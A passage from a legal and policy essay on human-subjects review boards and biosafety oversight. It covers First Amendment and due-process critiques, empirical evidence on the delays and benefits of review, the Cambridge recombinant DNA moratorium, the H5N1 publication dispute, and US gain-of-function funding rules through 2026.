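| Burden of proof | On the censor | No duty on officials to sue | On the researcher: fails the first test, may pass the second |

The missing deadline is a serious defect because delay can spoil a study that the board goes on to approve. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Indiana University in 2006, when Evan Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-imaging study of alcohol, with his students watching. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and approved the plan only after the semester had ended. The study eventually went ahead without the students.

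Chen quotes an account of the Minnesota drug study in the *Halikas* case, according to which the investigator had to convince the board. On that view, the board need not find a flaw before it refuses. The Common Rule assigns the burden of proof in much the same way, since a board may approve a study only after finding that it meets every criterion.

Boards may also share the bias that the Court suspected in film censors. Morris and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave mock review boards a series of invented proposals and gradually made unethical ones rarer. The participants kept flagging about the same percentage, apparently because they widened their idea of what was unethical. The experiment used mock boards, but the result suggests that a real board's rate of objections may be a poor measure of how dangerous the proposals are.

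The Court in *Lakewood* worried that a bad motive would be hard to prove, and the same problem arises with review boards. Lee Jussim and a collaborator at Rutgers study how far academics endorse extreme political views. After someone complained of "biased" questions, the two went through three investigations in six months. They suspected that a participant had objected for political reasons, but they knew only that someone had complained. This is Jussim's account, and a judge would have trouble checking either side's.

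How much these failures matter depends on whether the rule is content-neutral. A board that regulates injections is more like a building inspector than a film censor, so its failures would do little to help a drug researcher's First Amendment claim. But if a court treated the review of interviews as content-based, better procedure alone would not make it constitutional, because under *Freedman* a censor may refuse only unprotected expression. A sociologist's questions about trauma are neither obscene nor threatening, so a board that followed *Freedman* would have to approve nearly all of them.

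Weinstein defends the rule as neutral, which avoids that result. But under *Thomas*, even a neutral permit system for speech must have adequate standards and effective judicial review, which are two of the boards' weakest points.

### Chen's cure and the due process complaint

If the boards' discretion makes the Common Rule a content-based prior restraint, as Chen argues, almost no justification could save it. He would confine boards, in principle, to regulating the time, place and manner of research. They could still correct a false or misleading consent form, because a subject who agrees based on bad information has not really chosen. They could also act against speech that the First Amendment protects weakly or not at all, such as threats or a drug company's promotion of its product.

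Chen may not need to show that the Common Rule is content-based, because excessive discretion is a defect even in a content-neutral permit system for speech, and that defect could justify much the same remedy. He calls the changes "slight", which is probably right for medicine. For interviews, the changes have the same problem as Ram's test, since the wording of a question is part of both manner and content. If boards could treat wording as manner, they would keep much of the power that critics dislike.

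Daniel Stoddard argues in *Falling Short of Fundamental Fairness* (2010) that the IRB regulations violate due process, the constitutional requirement that government use fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. He objects that the regulations give boards broad discretion without the basic protections courts normally expect. This argument doesn't depend on treating research as speech, so it could help a medical researcher as well as a sociologist. But the researcher has to show that a board's refusal takes away a liberty or property interest, and Stoddard acknowledges the objection that it doesn't.

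Even if a court agreed with Hamburger, the likely result would be better procedure. That would not satisfy him, because a board could give the researcher a hearing and an appeal and still refuse the study.

### Testing the repairs

Most proposed reforms would improve some parts of the procedure and leave others alone.

| Reform | Time limit | Published reasons | Appeal | Breadth of criteria | Burden of proof |
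|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determined exemption | No wait for exempt studies | Unnecessary for exempt studies | Unnecessary for exempt studies | Unchanged for the rest | On whoever disputes the exemption |
| Review only above a risk threshold | No wait below it, if researchers apply it themselves | Unchanged above it | Unchanged above it | Narrower | Unchanged above it |
| Appeal body | Could add delay | Better if it publishes decisions | Yes, though not to a court | Could become clearer over time | Usually still on the researcher |
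| Sanction after the fact | No wait | A court explains its ruling | Through the courts | Depends on the law | On the accuser |
| Mudd Code | Three weeks | Signed comments and open deliberations | None | Three broad principles | Board must justify its demands |

*Self-determined exemption* would remove the permission requirement from the studies where the free speech objection is strongest. Among the proposals Chen collects, the AAUP's would exempt research on autonomous adults if it carries minimal risk or consists wholly of speech or writing that both sides enter into freely. The American Anthropological Association would limit the Common Rule to biomedical procedures and human experimentation. But a researcher eager to begin has an interest in finding the study exempt, and Chen doubts that researchers can be trusted to put their subjects first. Universities could check a sample of exemptions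 afterwards, which would deter some abuse without making everyone wait.

A risk threshold limits a permission requirement less than it seems to if the board decides whether a study meets it, because the researcher must still ask the board.

An appeal body would help with arbitrary refusals. Chen favors a national committee like those in Denmark and Norway, followed by judicial review in which judges would defer to the boards' expertise, as they do with government agencies. This arrangement would probably satisfy the test for neutral permits, but it fits less well with the rule for film censors, which requires a judge to decide whether the speech is protected.

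*Sanction after the fact* would end licensing for the studies it covered. Bhagwat quotes Judge Richard Posner on one advantage for a speaker, who gets a jury in a prosecution but not before a censorship board. The disadvantage is that the law would act only after a subject had been harmed.

The *Mudd Code*, a set of ten principles that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2025, would keep the boards but hold them to stricter rules. Boards would have to finish reviews within about three weeks, record their deliberations and open them to the public, and attach a reviewer's name to every comment. They would publish yearly figures on approval times and the number of revisions they demand. They could not reopen scientific questions that other experts had already reviewed, and a science advocate would attend every meeting.

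These measures would address many of the complaints about secrecy and delay but would do less to restrain a board's judgment. A board would have to justify each demand by one of the Belmont principles (autonomy, beneficence or justice), but a determined reviewer could fit almost any objection under one of them. The code is also inconsistent about low-risk research, which it places outside the board's mandate but then entitles to expedited review. It has no appeal body and no provision for a board that misses the three-week deadline. A film censor in that position would have to issue the license or go to court, but under the code the researcher would apparently keep waiting.

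## What human-subjects review prevents and what it costs

These delays would be easier to defend if boards prevented a good deal of harm. Researchers have measured the delays and the spending, though unevenly. Hardly anyone has measured the harm prevented, so most of the available figures support the critics.

### One proposal, many boards

For decades, a medical study at several hospitals usually needed approval from a board at each one. The repeated reviews were a nuisance for researchers, but they showed how differently boards could treat the same plan. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel (2002) told the President's Council on Bioethics, in *Session 2* of a hearing, that one of his own studies had needed review in 42 places.

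The law professor David Hyman collected several examples in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007). One was an observational study of 43 primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which the researchers had designed to qualify for expedited review. One board declared it exempt, 31 required full review, and one rejected it. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

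At least some of these boards must have misapplied the rules, since the same plan could hardly deserve both exemption and rejection. But the disagreement doesn't show which boards were wrong. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, discusses a five-country study whose authors complained that an overzealous committee had hampered their work in New Zealand. He points out that the New Zealand committee could equally have been the only one to notice the risks.

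One experiment got around this problem by sending three medical proposals with known flaws to boards at 32 major universities, 22 of which took part. According to Hyman, the boards applied inconsistent standards and mostly missed the flaws. One of the experimenters said that the boards' suggested changes would have "made bad research projects worse". The experiment used only three proposals, and the boards that took part may not have been typical. Still, it tested whether boards can recognize a bad study, which few others have done.

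The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried something similar with a made-up medical device. It contacted three independent boards, which have no ties to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, and one approved the proposal. That board later went out of business, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

### Time and money

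A 2005 study of 63 academic medical centers, which Hyman cites, found that running a review board cost between $171,000 and $4.7 million a year, with a median of $742,000. Reviewing one proposal cost roughly $430 to $640. Expedited reviews cost as much as full ones, probably because senior people did the expedited reviews.

Those sums are small next to the budget of a drug trial, but they leave out the time and money researchers put into getting approval. Staff on the VA study spent about 4,700 hours over 19 months getting approvals. In another study, 17 percent of the research budget went to getting seven more boards to approve a plan that the home board had already accepted. Researchers on a multi-center project described spending thousands of dollars on changes such as switching a form from Helvetica to Times New Roman.

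Estimates of delay vary widely, partly because researchers measure it from different starting points. The figures below come from Hyman, Hunter and Joshua Pearce, an engineer who argues in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* that slow review kills patients. Pearce's figures are from his reply to critics, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026).

| Setting | What the researchers timed | Result |
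|---|---|---|
| 43 VA clinics | Getting approval at each site | 52 to 798 days, with a median of about nine months |
| Committees in New South Wales, 2012 | Total time in review | 77 days on average: 45 with the committee, 32 with the researchers |
| A large multi-site study with a central board | From the kickoff call to the board's approval | Median of 216 days |
| A multinational stroke trial | From the first submission to a regulator until a site opened | Median of 784 days |
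| An experiment with "real-time" review | The board's turnaround | Fell from 63 days to 18.8 |

The stroke trial's figure covers much more than ethics review, so it is poor evidence against boards. The real-time experiment is more useful because it suggests a board can cut most of its turnaround time by changing how it works.

Since January 2020, most federally funded studies at more than one American institution have had to use a single review board. One of Pearce's critics, Min-Fu Tsan, argues that this rule ended the delays from duplicate review. Pearce disagrees, citing a 2023 study that found the rule had often moved the burden elsewhere or increased it.

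Duplicate review continued in places. *ACTIV trials*, on a group of large COVID-19 trials, reports that many American sites added local requirements, including reviews by their own boards. Central review isn't necessarily cheap. *Ten years of Central IRB review*, on a network of stroke trials, says that the NIH expected its central board to cost more than a board's standard operations. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* found too little data to compare central and local review on quality or efficiency, so Tsan's confidence seems premature.

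The effect of the exemptions added in 2018 is harder to trace. Boards report their caseloads to a federal registry, but not consistently enough to show whether they now review fewer studies. GAO found 96 organizations that had entered identical figures for each of their boards, and at least one had given every board the organization's combined total. One board GAO interviewed had stopped counting exempt studies, while another still counted them.

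### Counting the lives lost to delay

In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposed a way to estimate how many people die because ethics rules delay research. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on heart attack patients in 16 countries.

British doctors could enroll a patient after merely mentioning that the treatment was part of some research. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain contributed about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400, and the trial's leaders blamed the difference on the American consent rules. Whitney and Schneider's formula builds on theirs:

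Lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in the death rate × months of delay × increase in the share of patients treated

For the United States, they filled it in as follows:

- *Eligible patients:* American hospitals admitted 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987. About 31 percent would have been eligible for the treatment, which gives 19,633 a month.
- *Death rate:* The treatment reduced it by 5.6 percentage points.
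- *Delay:* The trial took 33.5 months to enroll 17,200 people. The United States enrolled about 12 a month and Britain 177. If the Americans had matched the British figure, enrollment would have finished about eight months sooner.
- *Share treated:* Use of the treatment rose from about 1 percent of eligible patients before the trial to 76 percent ten years later, an increase of 75 points.

Multiplying these gives about 6,600 deaths. The published figure is 6,538, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

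The estimate depends heavily on the assumed eight-month delay. If the Americans had enrolled as many patients per head of population as the British, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and the formula would give about 16,500 deaths. The trial's leaders assumed a delay of six months, which gives about 4,900. Nobody can check how many patients American doctors would have enrolled under British rules. Whitney and Schneider admit this, and also that few trials find such a large benefit for such a common illness. They write that a complete analysis would also count the lives that regulation saves.

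Hunter objects that some, and perhaps most, of the delay came from asking for consent, which researchers ought to do whether or not a board makes them. He is right that this part of the delay shouldn't be attributed to review itself. But the duty to ask for consent doesn't require 1,750 words, especially when the patient is having a heart attack, so regulation may still have caused some of the delay.

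He thinks the main problem is that the estimate is based on single studies instead of all the work researchers do. He argues that delaying a trial of a treatment that doesn't work causes no deaths, and that researchers do other useful work while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls. The point about ineffective treatments is a good reason not to apply the ISIS-2 figure to research in general. The point about researchers' other work is weaker, because if review delays every trial by two months, patients get every new treatment two months later, even if the number of trials stays the same.

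Such figures can be rough. A simpler Australian estimate attributes 60 cancer deaths a year to delays from review. Cancer kills about 36,000 Australians a year, and survival improves by about 1 percent annually, or 360 people. Review of one cancer trial took two months, so the estimate counts a sixth of that yearly improvement as lives lost to delay. It assumes that all the improvement comes from research and that Australian committees delay all of that research, including work done abroad.

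*The Python's Embrace* (Whitney, 2012) discusses a more recent trial, SUPPORT, which compared ways of helping very premature infants breathe. Doctors routinely used the treatments without asking for specific consent, but all 18 boards that reviewed the trial required it. Getting consent cost $200,000. Recruitment took 48 months, and Whitney says it would have taken 18 months if three-quarters of the eligible infants left out of the trial had joined.

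The consent requirement also affected who took part. Mothers whose infants were not enrolled were less likely to be white, to have insurance or to have finished high school, and their infants were more likely to die. The results therefore applied less well to some of the infants at greatest risk. This difference is better evidence than the count of lives lost, because the researchers could compare the two groups of mothers directly.

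Whitney has since written a book on the subject. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book concludes that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The 2011 method can't support that comparison because it doesn't estimate deaths prevented.

### The Michigan checklist

Critics often cite a project that Johns Hopkins University organized in Michigan hospitals to prevent catheter infections. Staff followed a short checklist that included washing their hands and removing unneeded catheters. The average infection rate fell by 66 percent across more than 100 intensive care units (O'Reilly, 2008).

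The organizers had treated the first phase as an effort to improve care, not as research on human subjects. After an anonymous complaint, OHRP disagreed with that classification, and in November 2007 it found that the project had broken the federal rules. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, says OHRP held that each hospital should have obtained approval from a board and consent from the patients and health care workers.

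Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wrote in *The New York Times* that Johns Hopkins had to halt the program in Michigan and its plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island. O'Reilly gives a narrower account, in which OHRP ordered the hospitals to stop collecting data on the project, which is different from telling nurses to stop using the checklist.

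OHRP (2008) closed the case in a letter that February, about three months after its finding. By then the hospitals had adopted the checklist as ordinary care and were sending Johns Hopkins only data that did not identify patients. OHRP therefore decided the hospitals were no longer doing human-subjects research and did not need a board's approval. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. OHRP's acting director, Ivor Pritchard, said in a public statement that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity" (OHRP, 2008).

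Pritchard did not consider this a reversal. He told The Hospitalist that the checklist had become standard practice, so using it was no longer an experiment on patients. This is a fair reading of the rule, but it has the odd result that the hospitals could have introduced the checklist without a board's permission as long as they weren't also trying to find out whether it worked.

Whitney cites another writer's warning that patients might have died if the delay had continued. Nobody seems to have shown that the three-month interruption caused any deaths. The case is also better evidence against the federal definition of research than against review boards, because a government office stopped the work and no board had refused it.

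### Why boards take on more work

Hyman thinks boards have strong incentives to be too cautious. If a board approves a study and a volunteer dies, the university faces lawsuits, newspaper stories and federal investigators. If it blocks a good study, the people who would have benefited never find out. The researcher knows, but has little reason to complain publicly because the next proposal has to go to the same board.

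Boards also learn to concentrate on paperwork, because inspectors can check it. Until June 2001, a single board at Johns Hopkins met every two weeks and handled 800 new proposals a year, about 30 per meeting. When a young, healthy volunteer died in a study there, federal investigators criticized the board's inadequate minutes and its use of subcommittees. Hyman complains that the investigators did not consider whether better minutes would have prevented the death.

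Meanwhile boards took on more tasks. Many had to check compliance with privacy law as well as confirm exemptions. *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007) found review requirements spreading to high schools and even to a kindergarten science fair in Tennessee.

Bledsoe and colleagues write mainly about Northwestern University, where several of them had served on or worked for the board. They describe social scientists struggling to fit their projects into forms designed for medicine and gradually learning what wording the board would approve. Board members learned what they could accept, and the two sides settled into an understanding that Bledsoe and colleagues call "consensual censorship". They can't say how common this was elsewhere. They also admit that board members sometimes spotted risks that the investigators had missed.

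Morris and colleagues make a similar complaint about more recent years, which they call an era of "hyper-protectionism". When Evan Morris asked Yale's board to approve the use of a new PET scanner in place of an old one, a reviewer warned him that replacing an MRI scanner, which he had not proposed, would need another committee's approval. Lee Jussim says the Rutgers board regularly tells social scientists to stop before they recruit more participants than planned, even when the study has no federal funding. These accounts of what irritates researchers don't show how often it happens.

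### Schneider's indictment and Annas's reply

Schneider combined most of these complaints in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), the fullest empirical case against the boards. He argues that they do much more harm than good and that the government should abolish them. In his view, requiring approval for every study is a "gruesomely inefficient" way to prevent rare abuses, and boards could not have stopped scandals as large as Tuskegee. He describes board members as amateurs who judge work they understand only superficially and spend most of their time on consent forms that no one reads.

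George Annas, who teaches health law at Boston University, reviewed Schneider's book in 2015 in *Research Censorship on Campus* and found its case "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling". He recommended it to every board in the country. He accepted much of what Schneider said about inconsistency, overreach and the lack of appeals, but wanted to reform boards rather than abolish them. He also doubted that boards are government agencies, and blamed universities for turning them into compliance offices.

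Annas responds to Schneider's figures by citing continuing controversies over risky research, including studies of extremely premature newborns "with drastically deficient consent", but gives no figures of his own. He may have had SUPPORT in mind, the trial Whitney used to show that boards demand too much consent. If so, Whitney thought the consent process was an expensive obstacle and Annas thought it had failed to inform the parents, and both could be right.

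Schneider and Annas disagree largely about what to do when a system has known drawbacks and unknown benefits. Hyman wrote that there is "no empirical evidence" that boards have any benefit. Whitney quotes this as a reason to abolish them, but it would be a much stronger reason if people had looked hard for a benefit and failed to find one.

### The search for a benefit

Edgar and Rothman (1995) wrote in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond* that the existence of boards had "unquestionably" tempered researchers' tendency to pursue their work without weighing the risks to other people. Harold Edgar is the Columbia law professor who later criticized Hamburger's treatment of risk. He and David Rothman offered no data, but they described one board's dealings with a researcher notorious for his casual attitude to consent. The board required a member to be present whenever he asked a subject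 for consent, which delayed his work so much that he left within months.

Edgar and Rothman were critical of boards and compared their formal structure to a "paper tiger". Most members work for the institution whose research they judge, and they rarely leave the committee room to see how researchers obtain consent. A board at UCLA had let investigators take schizophrenic patients off their medication during a trial.

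Some critics of review boards believe they do some good. Dreger (2024), in *Can We Protect Human Subjects and Intellectual Freedom?*, criticizes boards for delaying and distorting research, but thinks they have surely prevented some inadequate consent and unnecessary harm. Hunter cites indirect evidence of this from a study of ethics committees' decision letters. Most of the harms the committees identified were fairly minor, and preventing them counts as a benefit only if the committees judged them correctly.

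GAO reported in 2023 that nobody has a validated measure of how well boards protect people, citing several systematic reviews, including one by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady in 2011 and one by Stuart Nicholls and colleagues in 2015. Federal inspectors mostly check whether boards follow the rules, and neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed whether review protects subjects. Inspections are also infrequent. OHRP averaged seven a year from 2010 to 2021, although more than 1,600 American organizations ran boards that reviewed research supported by HHS. The FDA averaged 133.

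GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to look for a measure of effectiveness and use it where appropriate. HHS asked its advisory committee on research protections, which replied that training, accreditation and inspections were the best short-term options but only proxies for effectiveness (SACHRP 2023). After several more meetings, GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new measure.

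The benefit of review is hard to measure, partly because a harm that a board prevents leaves no record. If a board makes an investigator lower a dose, nobody can identify the volunteer who would have become ill. Researchers also drop designs before applying if they doubt a board will approve them. A doctor may drop a plan to withhold a proven treatment, and a sociologist may drop a harmless study. Neither idea appears in the board's files, so counting rejections misses much of the good that boards do and much of the damage.

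It is difficult to isolate what a review board adds, because almost every research university has one, which leaves few for comparison, and because sponsors, funding agencies and investigators also protect subjects. Basic totals were also missing in 2002, when Emanuel told the President's Council that nobody in the country could say how many trials were under way, how many people were in them or how many had died. While revising the Common Rule, federal officials considered a central database of adverse events, but dropped the idea after commenters doubted that it would be a valid measure.

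### Drug trials and interviews

The evidence differs by type of research. An experimental drug can kill a volunteer, so even a board that rarely catches a serious mistake might be worth having. But delay can also kill patients who are waiting for a good drug, and nobody has reliable totals for either kind of death. Some protection would remain without boards, because the FDA reviews new drug trials separately. The experiment with flawed proposals suggests that boards miss more than their defenders assume, but it doesn't show that trials would be as safe without boards.

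The drawbacks of review are best documented for medical research that adds little or no risk beyond that of ordinary care. The VA study was purely observational, and OHRP itself thought the Michigan checklist posed minimal risk. It is hard to see what patients gained from months of review in such cases.

Both sides have less evidence about interviews and surveys. Most of the measurements of time and money come from medicine, and the lives-lost formula doesn't obviously apply to oral history. The case against review rests mainly on individual complaints and on the old surveys Hamburger cites, which found that asking questions rarely did serious harm. If such harm is rare even without review, boards can't prevent much of it. Annas, who wants to keep boards for medical research, agrees with Schneider that they should not review surveys or interviews with adults.

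## Experiments that endanger people outside the laboratory

Human-subjects review relies heavily on consent, but consent cannot protect people outside the study. A survey respondent can decline to answer a question, and a volunteer can leave a drug trial, but nobody asks the people who live near a virus laboratory whether they accept the risk. If a virus escapes, it may infect people on another continent who have never heard of the laboratory.

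The injury surveys that Hamburger uses against review boards are also much less helpful here. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, yet the laboratory has a 99.5 percent chance of causing none in 50 years. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the laboratory was safe or whether a safety committee had helped, because a committee that halved the risk would almost certainly leave the same record. No laboratory could pay for the damage from such a pandemic, which limits what the threat of a lawsuit can achieve.

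### What a biosafety committee reviews

At American universities, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews much of this work. Its duties come from the NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976 and cover recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined together and that can copy itself in a living cell) and its synthetic equivalents. The committee must have at least five members, including two who have no other tie to the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. An IRB needs only one outside member, who does not have to represent the community or any other group.

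The current text from NIH sorts experiments into six categories:

| Permission needed | Example |
|---|---|
| NIH director and the committee | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and this could make a disease harder to control |
| NIH's science policy office and the committee | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum |
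| The committee and any other regulator involved | Transferring genes into human volunteers |
| The committee | Inserting DNA into a microbe that causes human disease |
| None, but the scientist must notify the committee on starting | Creating some kinds of genetically modified mice |
| None | Buying those mice |

A scientist who wants to insert DNA into a disease-causing microbe must first register the experiment with the committee. The registration describes the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the organism that will receive them, any protein the scientist hopes to produce, and the planned containment. The committee then independently assesses the containment, the facilities and the training of the staff. Laboratories have four levels of containment, and the choice depends on the microbe and what the scientist plans to do with it. The Guidelines describe risk assessment as "ultimately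 a subjective process", but the committee's questions are mostly about physical things, such as whether the laboratory can keep the organism in. Unlike an IRB, the committee does not have to weigh the importance of the knowledge the experiment might produce.

Biosafety committees are also less secretive than IRBs. *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of NIH's grants policy, requires institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting since June 2025 on a public website, with some redactions.

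Compliance with the Guidelines is a condition of NIH funding. If an institution receives any NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA research, all its research of that kind must comply, whoever funds it. If an institution doesn't comply, NIH can suspend its funding for such research there or require the institution to get NIH approval for each project. A company with no NIH funding is encouraged but not required to follow the Guidelines.

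NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines in August 2026. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms, and would apply at any institution that receives any NIH funding. It would also loosen some rules. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), a single committee member could approve certain lower-risk experiments, and genetically modified plants would no longer be covered. NIH took comments until October 19, and the new policy would take effect six months after its final publication, so the old Guidelines still apply in December 2026.

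In March 2026 the federal government gave up its claim to oversee privately funded research on human subjects, but five months later it proposed to extend its claim over privately funded research on germs.

### The Cambridge moratorium

In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. NIH issued its first Guidelines on June 23, 1976. That same day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for the work.

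Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that year that overflow audiences attended this hearing and a second one on July 7. At the second, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required either of the two highest levels of containment, then called P3 and P4. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to examine the matter.

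The two sides disagreed about the bacteria and about who should decide. Many biologists believed that science should regulate itself, and some thought that their voluntary pause had put this freedom at risk. It had, because after announcing that their experiments might be dangerous, they could hardly argue that the danger was no concern of their neighbors. Not all scientists favored the research. George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at Harvard, opposed it, as did the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

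The review board consisted of local citizens, including a former mayor, a structural engineer and a nurse. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously found that the research could go ahead safely under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. It also held that the pursuit of knowledge does not justify putting the public at risk unless the public is informed and willing to accept that risk.

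Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30, Dalton reported in the Crimson article *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council, including Vellucci, voted unanimously to adopt nearly all the board's recommendations. According to the Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, scientists could do experiments that needed no more than a P3 laboratory and a specified type of host bacteria, but nothing more dangerous. A new five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee all recombinant DNA experiments in the city.

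Cambridge is a useful test for the argument about licensing because its rules were a law that applied to everyone doing recombinant DNA research, rather than conditions attached to a grant. But the law limited only how the work was contained, and within those limits a scientist could pursue any question. The moratorium lasted about seven months and led to rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, so a critic could fairly say it achieved too little. However, a mayor who had wanted to stop the research ended up voting for it, and a committee of Harvard biologists probably could not have brought that about.

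Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA research around this time and passed none, so the federal rules remained a condition of grants.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by then it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

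Ram separates two dangers, escape and misuse. Fear of an escape was a reason to control or prevent the experiment, while fear of misuse was a reason to control the papers. A biosafety committee's usual questions about containment covered escape but not misuse. By the time the government's advisers took up the matter, both teams had finished their experiments and sent the results to *Science* and *Nature*.

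In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises HHS, recommended that the journals leave out key details. Kraemer and Gostin (2012), in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, concluded that the recommendation did not violate the First Amendment, because the journals were free to ignore it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had refused a similar request in 2005, when HHS asked it not to publish a mathematical model of botulism in the milk supply.

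A binding order would have been a prior restraint, and so much harder to defend. Even informal pressure can be unconstitutional if officials back it with threats, as Kraemer and Gostin point out. The clearest exception to the rule against prior restraint covers properly classified information that a researcher obtained under a security clearance. A publisher who lawfully obtains the same information may still print it, as the Pentagon Papers case showed.

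The two flu studies were not classified, and the government's main tool for controlling unclassified work is a grant condition that restricts the release of "sensitive" results. No court had ruled directly on such conditions, but the decision that freed Stanford's scientists to discuss their preliminary findings suggested that many would fail in court. The government could try to get around this by classifying the results. Kraemer and Gostin find that troubling, since the scientist's rights would then depend on a label that officials apply, often inconsistently and sometimes unnecessarily.

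Kraemer and Gostin distinguish the experiment from the paper less sharply than one might expect. They think that forcing the researchers to stop work, even just by threatening to cut their funding, also "could have violated" the First Amendment. That seems too cautious, because officials who decline to pay for a more contagious flu virus have a reason unrelated to what anyone publishes. Kraemer and Gostin's recommendation fits the distinction between experiment and paper better. They wanted committees modeled on IBCs to review seven classes of dangerous experiment at the institutions, and they preferred this to legal limits on scientific information. The committees could still advise a researcher to restrict access to the methods, but the researcher would not have to agree.

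The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012 after it saw revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. However, the Dutch government, which is not bound by the First Amendment, treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and required him to get a license before sending it to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

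The US government then restricted the experiments, mostly by controlling their funding. In October 2014 the White House halted new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS adopted a special review for such proposals. A broader policy issued in May 2024 combined that review with older rules on research that could be misused. It took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an order to replace it.

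Trump's Executive Order 14292 also directed agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a report on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026).

The replacement came on July 20, 2026. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent (United States Government, 2026). Research that seeks any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, cannot get federal money if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes resemble the classes of experiment that Kraemer and Gostin in 2012 wanted committees to review, but the government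 will now refuse to fund such work, however carefully a laboratory proposes to do it.

Prior review remains for doubtful cases. It works as follows:

1. The lead scientist decides whether a proposal falls, or might fall, within the definition, and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
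3. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
4. A single national review body makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days where practicable.

The funding agencies set up this body and officials sit on it, though the policy calls it "independent". Each year it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists reported that they had nothing to review. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the federal law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could lead to a fraud claim. The policy provides no appeal.

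The funding ban does not cover private money, though an institution that takes federal life sciences funds must look for privately funded work of this kind and report it every year. An institution without federal funds is "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. The government acknowledges that it would need a new statute to stop all such research.

The Risky Research Review Act would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to decide whether federal agencies may fund high-risk projects. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill, describes a board of eight specialists whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on July 30, 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). The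 committee had approved an earlier version by 8 to 1, but the full Senate never voted on it (Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025)). The bill applies to federal funding, so it would not cover a private laboratory that takes none.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Ended in December 2017 |
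| 2024 oversight policy | Replaced in July 2026 |
| May 2025 executive order | In force, including the suspension of projects |
| July 2026 policy | In force, but not yet fully working |
| Risky Research Review Act | On the Senate calendar, with no floor vote recorded; it lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |

The suspended projects will stay on hold until the national review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review body was due by October 18. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either November 17, 2026, or January 16, 2027. Neither the body nor the guidance seems to have appeared by early December. If so, some scientists have waited well over a year for a procedure for requesting permission.

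### Vague rules, lost vaccines and research abroad

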